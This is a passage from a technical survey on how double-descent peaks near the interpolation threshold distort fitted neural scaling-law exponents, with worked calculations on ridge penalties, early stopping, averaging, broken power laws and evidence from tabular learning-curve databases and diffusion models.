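Whether any of the sizes lands near the peak depends partly on luck and partly on their spacing. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to fall anywhere between two neighbouring sizes on a logarithmic axis. If the sizes double, the chance that one lands within 10% of the threshold, where the dense model's factor is 10 or more, is about 30%. If they are ten times apart, it is about 9%. A coarse grid therefore usually misses the peak, and the published curve looks clean even though it crosses from one power law to another. When a coarse grid does hit the peak, the raised point is one of very few, so it can change the fit considerably. With four sizes ten times apart, a tenfold bump at either end still shifts the exponent by 0.3.

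Widening the range of sizes reduces the peak's effect on the fitted exponent more than using a denser grid does. For a fixed number of evenly spaced sizes, the shift in the exponent from one raised point is inversely proportional to the logarithmic range they cover. Adding more sizes within the same range also puts more of them on the peak.

### Leaving out a band, or correcting for it

Dropping the sizes near the threshold works well against a single tall bump, but limiting the effect of the flanks requires dropping many more sizes. To keep every local exponent within 0.05 of its true value, the excluded band has to run from 1/21 of the threshold to 21 times the threshold, a range of about 440-fold. That would leave almost nothing of a sweep spanning a factor of 1,000.

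Choosing n and p far from the threshold is more efficient than deleting points afterwards. *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) does this in a sweep over the number of random ReLU features. The fit uses the five largest models, which have 200 to 5,000 features, and excludes those with 25, 50 and 100. Each training set has 20 samples per feature where possible, with a minimum of 10,000 samples and a maximum of 50,000. The largest model therefore gets 10 samples per feature, and the smallest in the fit gets 50. If each model reached the least-squares solution and the dense model's formula applied, the peak would lower the fitted exponent by only about 0.02. The paper's stated reason for excluding the small models is finite-size effects, so the protection against the peak comes mostly from the large number of samples per feature.

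A band must also be centred correctly, and redundant features can move the correct centre away from n = p. Singh and colleagues place it where the limit on the rank of the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss switches from the number of parameters to the number of samples. With a ridge penalty, *Double Trouble in Double Descent* finds the threshold slightly after p = n, because the penalty makes the model less flexible.

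Researchers disagree even on how to count a neural network's parameters when predicting its threshold. Boopathy and Fiete (2024), in *Unified Neural Network Scaling Laws and Scale-time Equivalence*, define a network's effective number of parameters as the largest number of training points it can fit. They use a heuristic argument to set this number to the cube root of the actual count, so a network with a million parameters would have an effective size of 100. But Belkin and colleagues' one-hidden-layer network reached its threshold where the raw count predicted. These estimates are so far apart that a researcher has to measure the threshold, for example by finding where the training error first reaches zero.

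Even the norm of the fitted weights is not a foolproof sign of a peak in the error. *Least Squares Regression Can Exhibit Under-Parameterized Double Descent* (2023) constructs linear models whose error peaks while they still have fewer parameters than samples. For some settings in its feature sweeps, the norm peaks although the test error does not. A sharp rise in the norm is therefore only a reason to look more closely at the error curve.

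When the threshold is known, correcting for the peak keeps more data than deleting points. In linear regression above the threshold, the excess error is an exact power law in n − p, so plotting it against n − p instead of n gives a straight line of slope −1 from the start. In the dense model below the threshold, multiplying each error by 1 − n/p before fitting leaves a pure n^(−a). The correction still helps if the threshold estimate is somewhat wrong. With an estimate 10% too low, the local exponent at n = 2p is 1.1, compared with 2 without the correction. But the correction assumes a minimum-norm fit and a peak of this particular shape, and neither is guaranteed for a deep network.

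### Local exponents, shifted windows and separate fits

Plotting the local exponent between neighbouring sizes takes almost no effort and often reveals the problem. For linear regression above the threshold, the local exponents between successive sizes 2p, 4p, 8p, 16p and 32p are 1.58, 1.22, 1.10 and 1.05. This steady drift means that no single exponent describes the window. Levi uses local slopes within a fixed window as the estimator for a different curve, the rate at which a model fails all k attempts at a problem. He finds that the slope depends on how much training data the model had, which a single global fit would have hidden.

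The drawback is that local exponents are sensitive to noise. An independent uncertainty of 5% in each measured error gives an uncertainty of 0.10 in the local exponent between two sizes that differ by a factor of two, which is as large as the bias at ten times the threshold. The cause of a drift can also be ambiguous, because both the peak and a floor can lower the local exponents. Above the threshold the two can in principle be distinguished, since a floor takes the local exponent towards zero, while a receding peak takes the exponent of the excess error towards a positive constant. Below the threshold they look alike until the local exponent turns negative.

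Refitting with shifted windows averages out more of the noise. As a seven-size window moves up past a single tenfold bump, the bump enters at the large end and leaves at the small end. The resulting shifts in the exponent are −0.36, −0.24, −0.12, 0, +0.12, +0.24 and +0.36, then zero. Few other causes would produce this steady climb and sudden drop. The test needs more sizes than the fit itself, and agreement between two neighbouring windows is weak evidence because they share six of their seven points.

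If the sweep crosses the threshold, the two sides need separate fits, because their exponents can differ for reasons unrelated to the peak, as in the sparse-feature model of Sous and Winer. Splitting the curve leaves fewer points on each side, and those nearest the threshold still bias the fitted exponent, downwards below the threshold and upwards above it. Separate fits can therefore exaggerate a difference between the two exponents or create one. In the dense model, the true exponents for excess error are a below the threshold and 1 above it. With a = 0.3 and windows that begin or end at a factor of four from p, the fits give 0.24 and 1.06.

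### A formula that can bend upwards

The remaining option is a formula that permits a peak. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, first show that the usual formulas cannot do so. The derivative of a power law, with or without a floor, never changes sign, and the same holds for two more elaborate formulas from earlier work. Their alternative joins several power laws smoothly, as astronomers already did for other data:

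error = E + A n^(−c₀) × (1 + (n/n₁)^(1/f₁))^(−c₁f₁) × …

with one bracket for each "break", or change of slope. When n is much smaller than n₁, the bracket is close to 1 and the exponent is c₀. When n is much larger, the bracket behaves like (n/n₁)^(−c₁), and the exponent becomes c₀ + c₁. The constant f₁ sets how gradual the change is. A peak needs two breaks. At the first, c₁ must be negative enough to make the error rise, and at the second, c₂ has to turn it down again.

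Each break adds three constants to the original three, so a curve with one peak, which has two breaks, needs nine. The worked example has only seven sizes, too few to determine them. Caballero and colleagues acknowledge that the formula may need many measurements. On some GPT-3 tasks, seven model sizes were enough to predict an eighth, but on many others the results varied so much between runs that a fit would need considerably more.

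They fit the formula with a coarse search over all the constants, followed by nonlinear least squares. To choose the number of breaks, they hold back the largest few sizes and keep the version that predicts them best. They suggest the same test for deciding how many early sizes to drop, because points before a sharp break are often useless for predicting what comes after it. Someone who cares only about sizes beyond a peak can therefore use the test to choose where an excluded band should end. But if the held-back sizes are still on the peak's descending side, the test favors a steep exponent that won't hold at larger sizes.

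For numerical stability, their loss uses log(error + 1) instead of log(error). When errors are well below 1, log(error + 1) is nearly the error itself, so a size at the peak has far more weight in the fit than sizes with small errors, whereas a robust loss would limit the peak's influence.

The formula can fit a peak that is already in the data. Caballero and colleagues show this for Transformers (the standard architecture for language models) trained to translate, where the fitted curve follows the peak and predicts points beyond it. But the formula cannot predict a peak, or any other sharp break, from the points before it. In their study of four-digit addition, the slope changed at about 415 training examples, and they could predict the rest of the curve only when the fit included training sets of at least 720 examples. Even in a simulation without noise, they needed sets of at least 415.

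In *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) come closest to directly measuring how much these choices worsen predictions. They fitted several formulas to the early part of each test curve and scored the predictions for the rest. The test data included 16 neural-network curves with double descent and 192 ordinary curves from large language models. They also trained their own network to extrapolate, using 1.6 million artificial curves, some of which fall, rise and fall again. The scores are root-mean-square errors in the logarithm, so 0.10 means that a typical prediction is off by about 10%.

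| Method | Curves with double descent | Language-model curves |
|---|---|---|
| Power law | 0.114 | 0.073 |
| Power law with floor | 0.114 | 0.055 |
| Broken power law | 0.047 | 0.100 |
| Lee and colleagues' network | 0.034 | 0.027 |

On curves with a peak, the broken power law cuts the error by more than half, while adding a floor to the ordinary power law makes no difference. On the language-model curves the ranking reverses, and the broken power law does worst of the formulas tested. The extra constants help when there is a peak to describe and hurt otherwise. These scores measure how well each formula predicts, not how accurate its exponent is, so they support the calculations above only indirectly.

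Where the window ends also matters. If the last points fall where the error is rising, the broken power law continues the rise indefinitely. Lee and colleagues' network predicts that the error will turn down at some uncertain later size, because every rising curve in its training set eventually did. When they removed the rising segments from the artificial curves, the network's prediction error on the double-descent data rose from 0.033 to 0.051, while its prediction error on the 192 language-model curves stayed at 0.027.

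Neither method predicts a peak from the first descent alone. Lee and colleagues deliberately left that case out of the network's training, on the grounds that a falling curve contains no sign of a later rise. The formula a − n/(p − n) suggests that this is slightly too pessimistic for linear models, where the local exponent starts to fall well before the error starts to rise. At a tenth of the threshold the exponent has fallen by 0.11, and detecting that on a doubling grid would require measuring errors to within a few per cent.

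## Ridge, early stopping and averaging: what happens when the peak is removed

A researcher can change the training, rather than the fit, so that no peak appears. Ridge penalties, early stopping and averaging do this by limiting how much the model amplifies noise in weak directions. They are less effective at correcting the fitted exponent, because a penalty that flattens the top of the peak can leave its sides almost unchanged. Some penalties also change the exponent itself.

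### How a penalty rounds the peak

With a ridge penalty λ, training minimises the sum of squared errors plus λ|w|². The fit then multiplies by σᵣ/(σᵣ² + λ) in each direction, where the fit without a penalty divides by the singular value σᵣ. This factor is close to 1/σᵣ when σᵣ² is much larger than λ, but it goes to zero as σᵣ does. Its maximum is 1/(2√λ), so no direction can amplify noise by more than that. The drawback is that the fit also shrinks the true weight in each direction by the factor σᵣ²/(σᵣ² + λ).

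Li and Goldenfeld (2026), in *Broken Ergodicity and the Violation of the Fluctuation–Dissipation Theorem Lead to Generalization*, treat the threshold as a critical point, like the temperature at which a metal becomes superconducting. Near such a point, quantities diverge as powers of the distance from it, and physicists call these powers critical exponents. For linear regression with independent features of equal variance, the test error without a penalty diverges as s²/|1 − p/n|, so its critical exponent is 1. (Critical exponents measure distance from the threshold and have no direct connection with the scaling exponent.) A weak penalty rounds off the divergence:

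test error ≈ s²/√((1 − p/n)² + 4λ/p).

Li and Goldenfeld rescale the inputs, so their penalty is λ/p in this notation. At n = p the error is (s²/2)√(p/λ), so a penalty 100 times larger lowers the peak tenfold. The penalty noticeably affects the error only where |1 − p/n| is below about 2√(λ/p), and the same increase widens this range tenfold. Simulations with 10,000 samples matched the formula for weak penalties but deviated from it for stronger ones. The peak also moved to slightly fewer features than samples, by an amount proportional to λ. *Double Trouble in Double Descent* reported a shift in the opposite direction for random features.

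The next table uses the earlier example with p = 100, s² = 1 and |b|² = 10. The two penalised columns come from the effective-ridge formula, which becomes n = Σ eᵢ/(eᵢ + k) + λ/k with a penalty λ.

| n | Excess error, no penalty | λ = 0.1 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 5.7 |
| 90 | 11.0 | 8.6 | 3.2 |
| 100 | infinite | 15 | 2.7 |
| 110 | 11.1 | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| 200 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.84 |
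| 1,000 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

A ridge penalty of λ = 0.1 makes the error at n = p finite but has almost no effect at n = 200, where the local exponent is still about twice its true value. The penalty changes the error there noticeably only when 4λ/p is comparable to (1 − 0.5)², which means a λ of about 6.

### The best penalty when all features have equal variance

The penalty of 10 in the table is the best one, and it is the same for every n. With a penalty, the average excess error is a sum over all p directions,

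Σ (λ²|b|²/p + s²σᵣ²)/(σᵣ² + λ)²,

where σᵣ is zero in directions the data do not cover. The first part comes from shrinking the true weights and the second from label noise. Differentiating with respect to λ shows that every term with non-zero σᵣ is smallest at

λ = s² p/|b|².

The best penalty does not depend on σᵣ, so it is the same for every direction and every training set. At this penalty the error simplifies to s² Σ 1/(σᵣ² + λ). An extra sample never lowers any singular value, so it never raises the error.

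*Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues, 2020) proves that extra data never raises the expected test error of ridge regression with the best penalty, for any sample size n, any number of features p and any true weights. The proof assumes independent normal features of equal variance, a target that is linear in them, and noise of constant variance. The result also holds for any penalty above the best one, so extra data can hurt only when the penalty is too small. The paper also proves that larger models are never worse when the p features are a random projection of a normal input and the penalty is tuned for each p.

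Their experiments went beyond these assumptions. With 15 features of variance 10 and another 15 of variance 1, the unpenalised error peaked near n = 15 and again at n = 30. Tuning the penalty removed both peaks, but the best penalty now varied with n. With random ReLU features on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, tuning removed the peak both when the number of samples varied at p = 500 and when the number of features varied at n = 500. For five-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-100 photographs, tuned weight decay (the neural-network version of a ridge penalty) made the error "largely monotonic" in model size. No single penalty was best for all the networks.

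Even with the best ridge penalty for each sample size n, adding data can raise test error. In a counterexample with two features, 98% of samples contain only the first feature and have label 1. The rest contain only the second and have label +20 or −20 at random. The expected test error rises from below 8.157 at n = 1 to above 8.179 at n = 2, because two samples can include both features and the same penalty then applies to a clean feature and a very noisy one. The example shows that the theorem does not extend to all data distributions, but the increase is only about 0.3%, so it matters little in practice.

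Nakkiran and colleagues conjectured that tuned ridge regression also never gets worse with more data when normal features have unequal variances. Patil and Du (2023), in *Generalized equivalences between subsampling and ridge regularization*, proved this conjecture in the limit where n and p grow together, for much more general data and without assuming a linear target. *More is Better in Modern Machine Learning* proves the corresponding result for random features, for increases in either n or p, assuming the features behave like normal variables. These results depend on tuning the penalty. *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (2024) plots error against p/n and finds that it can still rise and fall when the penalty is fixed. The same holds for the lasso, which penalises absolute weights instead of squared ones.

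Tuning can reverse the advice to avoid n = p. Hastie and colleagues found in their misspecified examples that a tuned model does best when its number of features is as close as possible to the number of samples.

A tuned curve without a peak can still give a biased exponent. In the example with λ = 10, the local exponent between n = 2p and n = 4p is 1.40, compared with 1.58 without a penalty and a true value of 1. A fit to seven sizes from 2p to 128p gives 1.11 with the penalty and 1.14 without it. Most of the bias remains after tuning because the best penalty is small compared with the singular values this far above the threshold.

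### Tuning in the power-law model

In Maloney and colleagues' simulations of the dense latent-feature model, the best penalty removed the peak and left an error close to a constant times (1/n + 1/p)^a. Zhang derives this form for noiseless labels, with a correction factor that depends on n/p. The factor equals 1 when a = 1 and is about 1.10 at n = p when a = 0.3.

The best penalty scales as p^(1−a) while p is well below n, and levels off once p is well above n. The model is symmetric in samples and features, so the same holds with n and p exchanged. If n and p grow together, the best penalty keeps changing. With a = 0.3, increasing both a thousandfold makes it about 126 times larger.

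In Zhang's plots, a penalty 100 times too large raises the error at every model size, but one 100 times too small has little effect except near n = p, where it only partly removes the peak. If researchers tune the penalty on small models and then keep it fixed, a peak could therefore return in larger runs that come close to n = p.

The next table gives the local exponent for a = 0.3, with and without tuning, calculated from Zhang's formula including the correction factor.

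| n | No penalty | Tuned penalty |
|---|---|---|
| p/2 | −0.70 | 0.18 |
| p/5 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| p/10 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| p/20 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| p/100 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

Tuning helps greatly near the threshold, but its benefit almost disappears far from it. When n is much smaller than p, both local exponents are approximately a − n/p for every a, so the limited number of features bends the curve whether or not there is a peak at larger n.

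How much tuning improves a fitted exponent therefore depends on the fitting window. With seven sizes from p/256 to p/4, tuning improves the estimate from 0.24 to 0.27. If the largest size is 0.9p, tuning changes the estimate from a nonsensical −0.12 to 0.23. This second estimate looks believable but is still more than 20% too low, and the researcher sees no peak that would suggest a problem.

### Early stopping

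Gradient descent with very small steps, starting from zero weights, learns the direction vᵣ at a rate proportional to σᵣ². After training time t it has covered a fraction 1 − exp(−σᵣ²t) of the distance to the minimum-norm fit along vᵣ, so it multiplies noise in that direction by (1 − exp(−σᵣ²t))/σᵣ, which never exceeds 0.64√t. With a ridge penalty λ, the corresponding factor never exceeds 1/(2√λ), so training for time t acts roughly like a penalty of 1/t.

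Training also takes much longer to converge near the threshold. Li and Goldenfeld find that the time needed grows as 1/(1 − p/n)², so making the gap between p/n and 1 ten times smaller requires a hundred times as much training. At n = p, the error keeps growing in proportion to √t, where t is training time. The height of a measured peak therefore depends on training time, and a sweep with a fixed number of steps can show a small peak where training to convergence would produce a much larger one.

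Early stopping works almost as well as the best ridge penalty when all features have equal variance. In the example at n = p = 100, stopping at the best time gives an excess error of about 2.78, compared with 2.70 for the best ridge penalty. Early stopping cannot do better than ridge here because the best time to stop differs from one direction to another.

Kramp, Lindner and Helias (2026), in *Dynamics of neural scaling laws in random feature regression*, analyse early stopping when the features have the dense model's power-law spectrum. Their labels are noiseless, but random noise of variance proportional to 1/β disturbs every weight update. The test error first falls as the model learns the strong directions, then rises as noise accumulates in the weights. The best stopping time is

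t = (β/2) × a/(1 + a),

which depends on neither n nor p. Simulations at the threshold, with n = p = 100 and a = 0.5, followed this formula. In similar simulations, a stronger ridge penalty limited the later rise but hardly changed the minimum.

Stopping at the best time changes the exponent. After time t, the model has learned the roughly (nt)^(1/(1+a)) directions with n eᵢ t above about 1. The unlearned part of the target then falls as n^(−a/(1+a)), whereas the minimum-norm fit to noiseless labels has exponent a. With a = 0.5, early stopping gives an exponent of 0.33 instead of 0.5. Kramp and colleagues find the same exponent for the error at the best stopping time, apart from a correction for finite p that was large enough in their simulations to affect a fit.

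### Averaging several models

The effect of averaging on the peak depends on the kind of averaging. If K models each train on a separate data set of n samples, with n above p, the average of their predictions has an excess error of s² p/(K(n − p − 1)). This divides the whole curve by K, so the peak remains and every local exponent is unchanged.

Averaging over random starting weights does not remove the peak either. When n is below p, training never changes the weights in directions the data do not cover, and Li and Goldenfeld show that a random start adds to the error from the missed signal there. Averaging K models trained on the same data divides this added error by K, but all K models fit the same label noise, which still causes a peak.

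Training each model on a random subset of the data does remove it. Patil and Du prove that averaging minimum-norm fits over all subsets of m samples is equivalent, for large n and p, to a single ridge fit on the full data with a larger penalty. When all features have equal variance and m is below both n and p, their equations give

λ = (n − m)(p − m)/m.

In the example with n = p = 100, subsets of 73 samples correspond to the best penalty of 10. One fit to 73 samples has an excess error of about 5.5, and averaging the fits over all such subsets reduces this to 2.7. A single fit to all 100 samples has infinite expected error, so in this example leaving about a quarter of the data out of each fit lowers the expected error.

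Averaging over independently drawn features does the most for the exponent. In the dense model, let U be the table of random coefficients that define the features, X the latent features of the training inputs and A = XU the features the model receives. For a test input with latent features x, the minimum-norm prediction is xᵀUAᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹y. If U consists of independent standard normal numbers, its average for a given A is Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹A. The average prediction for p > n is therefore

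xᵀXᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y,

which is exactly the minimum-norm fit to all the latent features. The limit on p has disappeared, and so has the factor 1/(1 − n/p). With K models, noiseless labels and n below p, the error is

C n^(−a) × (1 + (1/K) × n/(p − n)).

Averaging ten models reduces the factor from 10 to 1.9 at n = 0.9p, and from 2 to 1.1 at n = 0.5p. For a = 0.3 and seven sizes from p/256 to p/4, the fitted exponent is 0.29, which is closer to the true value than the 0.27 from tuning. With label noise, averaging removes the part of the noise error that grows near the threshold but leaves the constant a s².

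*More is Better in Modern Machine Learning* cites a result by Jacot and colleagues that, when n exceeds p, the average random-features model resembles kernel regression with a larger ridge penalty. Averaging therefore removes the peak on both sides of n = p, but only sample sizes below p follow the pure power law. Averaging K models also takes K times the computation, and the exact cancellation depends on the features being random sums of normal variables.

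### Which exponent a penalised sweep measures

A model with infinitely many features and a power-law spectrum has no peak to remove, but the choice of penalty still changes the exponent. *Generalization Error Rates in Kernel Regression* (Cui, Loureiro and colleagues, 2021) works out the possible exponents. Earlier studies had reported conflicting ones, some using noiseless labels and a constant penalty, others using noisy labels and a tuned penalty.

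A short argument gives the same exponents. As before, let the eigenvalues fall as i^(−(1+a)) and the target's variance along direction i as i^(−(1+c)), with c below 2(1 + a). A fit that learns the first m directions misses an amount proportional to m^(−c) and adds a noise error of about s² m/n. The penalty determines m:

- With no penalty, m is about n, which gives the exponent c and then the noise plateau, as before.
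- With a fixed penalty added to the sum of squared errors, the fit learns the directions with n eᵢ above λ, so m grows as n^(1/(1+a)). The exponent is c/(1 + a) at first and a/(1 + a) once noise dominates.
- With a fixed penalty added to the average squared error, m stops growing and the error levels off even without noise.
- With a tuned penalty and noticeable noise, the best m balances the two errors and grows as n^(1/(1+c)). The exponent is then c/(1 + c).

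The next table gives the values for a = 1 and c = 2.

| Penalty | Exponent while noise is negligible | Exponent once noise dominates |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0 |
| Fixed, added to the sum | 1 | 0.5 |
| Fixed, added to the average | 0 | 0 |
| Tuned at each size | 2 | 0.67 |

So the same data and features give exponents from 0 to 2. Whether a "fixed" penalty lets the error keep falling depends on whether the software adds it to the sum or to the average of the squared errors, a detail that is easy to overlook.

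A small fixed penalty can also bend the curve partway through a sweep. The penalty has little effect until it exceeds n times the smallest eigenvalue the fit uses, which happens near n = λ^(−1/a). If a = 1 and the penalty, added to the sum of squared errors, is a thousandth of the largest eigenvalue, the bend comes at a few thousand samples. In the example without noise, the exponent changes from 2 to 1 at the bend. The error keeps falling on both sides, so a researcher could mistake the bend for a property of the data. Cui and colleagues mention such regularisation-induced crossovers but focus on those caused by noise.

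Noise still changes the scaling exponent when the penalty is tuned. With c = 2 and a noise standard deviation of 0.01, the noiseless regime ends near n = 100 and the noisy one starts near n = 10,000, according to the formulas of Cui and colleagues and ignoring constant factors. A fit between those sizes would give an exponent between 2 and 0.67, depending on the window. Cui and colleagues saw similar crossovers on real data sets. Choosing the penalty by cross-validation, which tests each candidate on held-out parts of the training data, caused further deviations at small n because cross-validation works poorly with few samples.

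For some tasks, the exponents with and without a tuned penalty are nearly the same. *More is Better in Modern Machine Learning* identifies a class of power-law tasks in which the best penalty is zero or so small that the training error is far below the test error. Standard image data sets with a convolutional kernel fall into this class. Adding enough label noise takes a task out of it.

A penalty that changes with model size can create a peak as well as remove one. *The Mathematical Theory of Double Descent as Shrinkage not Overfitting* (Yu, 2025) studies multilayer networks with a penalty on the products of weights along each path from input to output. The theory's guarantees for small networks require a penalty that grows with width up to the threshold. The error rises there because the penalty shrinks the model too much, not because the model fits noise. Yu does not claim that this explains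 double descent in unpenalised networks. Still, the result means a peak in a penalised sweep may come from the penalty schedule, in which case more regularisation could make it worse.

An exponent from a tuned sweep is the right one for forecasting larger runs that will also be tuned. It is less informative about the spectrum of the data or about an unpenalised model. Exponents from two studies are comparable only if their penalties changed with n and p in the same way.

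## Measured learning curves: tabular data and neural networks

In learning curves measured on tabular data, most double descent peaks come from a few classifiers, and the clearest are near n = p. Neural networks can also have a peak, but its position depends on the number of outputs, the training time and the data, so the parameter count alone is rarely enough to locate it.

### How the Learning Curves Database tests for a peak

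The Learning Curves Database 1.1 of Yan and colleagues covers 265 tabular classification datasets. They trained each learner on 16 samples from each dataset, then on sets that grew by about 9% per step, and recorded the share of held-out samples it misclassified at each size. They repeated every curve on 25 splits of the data, using the software's default settings. Their main results use a curated selection of 72 datasets that excludes those that are too easy.

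They call a curve ill-behaved if it is not monotone, meaning the error rises somewhere, or not convex, meaning it bulges above a straight line between two of its points. A peak needs three training set sizes, with a higher error at the middle one than at the other two. The test first finds the largest bulge in the averaged curve. It then uses paired t-tests over the 25 repeats to check that the bulge is significant and that the error rises before it and falls after it.

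Searching a whole curve for its worst point can produce false positives, so Yan and colleagues divide the 5% significance level by the number of pairs or triples of sizes. A curve that runs to 10,000 samples has 75 sizes, which form 2,775 pairs and 67,525 triples. With that many triples, a bulge must have a p-value below 0.0000007 to count as significant. The test is strict, and it also misses a peak when the largest bulge is elsewhere on the curve.

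Yan and colleagues report in their preprint that, without feature scaling, 14.3% of curves on the 72 datasets were ill-behaved and 4.4% had a peak. The published version adds four modern learners, raising the shares to 14.9% and 5.0%. They write in the preprint that the analysis excludes quadratic discriminant analysis, but the preprint's rates for individual learners reproduce its totals only if that learner is included. Without it, the shares are 12.6% and 4.0%.

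A test at the 5% level can flag up to 5% of curves by chance, so the overall share of curves with peaks is not convincing by itself. The differences between learners are more informative. Eleven learners, including decision trees and ensembles of trees, had no peak in any of their 792 curves, so false alarms must be much rarer than 5%. However, a statistically significant peak can be small. The test flagged 45 of the 72 curves of a dummy classifier that always predicts the most common class, and at least 26 of those 45 were nearly flat. Yan and colleagues left this classifier out of their totals.

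### Which learners peak, and what scaling changes

By the preprint's rates, 73 curves peaked, 27 of them from linear discriminant analysis (LDA). LDA is closely related to the pseudo-Fisher discriminant, in which Duin and others studied peaking in the 1990s. The table gives the percentage of the 72 datasets on which each learner peaked. Min-max scaling maps each feature to the range from 0 to 1, and standardisation gives it mean 0 and variance 1.

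| Learner | No scaling | Min-max | Standardised |
|---|---|---|---|
| LDA | 37.5 | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| Ridge classifier | 13.9 | 1.4 | 12.5 |
| Small neural network | 8.3 | 6.9 | 0 |
| Bernoulli naive Bayes | 8.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Support vector machine (RBF kernel) | 6.9 | 2.8 | 0 |
| Gaussian naive Bayes | 2.8 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| Tree ensembles | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The LDA peaks are the best evidence in the database for the theory. Yan and colleagues plotted the position of each peak against the number of features and found the two approximately equal. We should not expect an exact match, because LDA first subtracts the mean of each class, which uses up about one sample per class, and because the database codes categories as 0/1 columns, some of which are redundant. Scaling the features does not move or shrink the peak, since LDA makes the same predictions after any rescaling.

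The 37.5% is also an underestimate. About 15% of the 72 datasets have fewer than 16 features, so their threshold comes before the first measured size. Among the other 61 or so datasets, LDA peaked on about 44%.

The two kinds of scaling affect the ridge classifier differently, probably because its penalty stays fixed. A feature with a standard deviation of 0.1 after min-max scaling has a standard deviation of 1 after standardisation, which makes the same penalty 100 times weaker relative to the feature's variance. Min-max scaling therefore has much the same effect as a stronger penalty, and it removes nearly all the peaks. The database contains results for untuned penalties, so its counts are weak evidence about tuned models.

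The neural network's peaks come from very small final batches, not from an interpolation threshold. Yan and colleagues noticed that the peaks occurred at the same few training sizes on different datasets. The software trains in batches, and at certain training sizes the last batch contains only one or a few samples. With batches of 200, for example, a training set of 401 leaves one sample over. Updates from such small batches disturb the training, and standardising the features removed all of these peaks.

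Most of the added learners, such as CatBoost (boosted trees) and TabPFN (a pretrained model), had well-behaved curves. TabNet, a deep network, had ill-behaved curves on 74.3% of the 265 datasets. This was mostly because its error dropped suddenly at some training set size, which violates convexity but doesn't produce a peak.

### Fit error and exponent bias

Yan and colleagues also fitted power laws to the curves, after removing flat ones. The geometric mean of the squared fitting error was more than ten times as large for non-monotone curves as for monotone ones, which corresponds to a misfit more than three times as large. The error grew with the size of the violation of monotonicity.

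This is only indirect evidence that peaks distort exponents. The earlier calculations showed that a close fit can give the wrong exponent, and that a tall bump in the middle of the window can make the fit poor without changing the exponent. The non-monotone group also contains many curves that are not peaked. In the preprint, 4.4% of curves peaked, while 7.1% dipped, meaning their error rose and had not recovered by the largest size.

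The fitted formula, a − b(d + n)^(−c), had a free shift d. For linear regression above the threshold, the excess error is an exact power law in n − p − 1, so a fit with d = −(p + 1) would recover the correct exponent right next to the peak. But no choice of d can reproduce a curve that rises and then falls, so a poor fit across the peak does not show how wrong the exponent would be in a fit to only one side.

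Measuring error by misclassification rate also limits the size of the bump, because the rate cannot become infinite. Suppose a classifier for two equally common classes has a trend error of 10% at the threshold. Random guessing gives an error of 50%, so the bump is at most about fivefold. If it falls on the second of seven sample sizes, each double the last, a fivefold bump raises the fitted exponent by 0.17, compared with 0.24 for the tenfold bump considered earlier. For a poor classifier with a trend error of 40%, the bump is too small to matter.

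### Why version 1.0 showed fewer peaks

Mohr, Viering and colleagues (2023), however, concluded in *LCDB 1.0* that the large majority of curves in the first version of the database were monotone, convex and free of peaks. Yan and colleagues later applied their own test to those curves. The table compares the result with that in the preprint of version 1.1, using all datasets and unscaled features.

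| | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Learners | 20 | 28 |
| Datasets | 196 | 265 |
| Growth per step | 41% | 9% |
| Missing results | 11.9% | 3.0% |
| Ill-behaved curves | 8.1% | 14.4% |
| Curves with a peak | 2.5% | 4.7% |

The finer grid is an obvious reason for the difference, because a narrow peak can fall between two sizes of the old grid. The new grid always has at least two sizes within 10% of the threshold, but the old grid has a size there only about 58% of the time.

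The newer version also includes more learners and datasets and has fewer gaps. Yan and colleagues interpolated the old curves to the length of the new ones so that the same correction for multiple testing applied to both. Interpolation adds no information, so this made the test on the old curves stricter than their number of measurements called for.

The two papers disagree about how the samples were drawn. Mohr and colleagues say they drew the training samples independently at each size. Yan and colleagues say each training set contains the previous one, and that version 1.0 worked the same way. Nested sets share most of their samples, which makes differences between sizes less noisy and easier to detect. If Mohr and colleagues' description is correct, some of the additional peaks may come from a more sensitive comparison. Repeating the test on every fourth size of version 1.1 would isolate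 the effect of the grid.

The original criterion, in version 1.0, required a rise between neighbouring sizes and a steady fall towards the end of the curve, with no test of significance. Such a rule can count noise as a peak, yet Mohr and colleagues still found peaks to be rare. In both versions, most learners have no peak on most tables.

### Deep double descent

*Deep Double Descent*, a 2019 paper by Preetum Nakkiran and five co-authors, reported double descent in larger neural networks, including convolutional networks that classify photographs and Transformers that translate between languages. The effect appeared when they varied model size, training time or the number of samples. *Understanding “Deep Double Descent”*, a summary from the time of the paper's release, highlights a case in which training on 4.5 times as much data increased the test loss. Nakkiran's linear-regression study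 then reproduced this increase in a simpler setting.

This happens because, as in a linear model with n just below p, more data brings the network closer to its interpolation threshold. Noisy labels again made the peak much larger.

The sample-wise effect depended on conditions that are easy to avoid. *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021) recounts that more data hurt only medium-sized models trained for a fixed, large number of passes through the data. With early stopping, the effect did not appear at any model size in the 2019 paper's experiments. These experiments showed that a sample sweep on a deep network can have a peak, but did not measure how a peak changes a fitted exponent.

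### Diffusion models: a threshold at n × m

A diffusion model generates images by removing noise step by step. Training adds random noise to real images and fits a network to predict that noise. This is a regression problem, but each image can appear with many noise patterns, so there can be more training examples than images.

Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026), in *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models*, gave each of n images m fixed noise patterns. They first solved a random-features model in which each of the d pixels has its own p weights, for a total of pd weights. The nm noisy images have d pixels each, so they provide nmd equations. The test loss peaks when the number of weights equals the number of equations, which happens at p = nm, so the peak is at n = p only when m = 1.

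They then trained U-Nets, the convolutional networks common in image generation, on small greyscale photographs of faces. The training sets had 512 to 8,192 images, and the networks had 29,000 to 240 million parameters. The peak moved to larger networks when either n or m increased. It occurred roughly where the number of parameters equals nmd, which is about 17 million for 2,048 images of 32 × 32 pixels with 8 noise patterns each.

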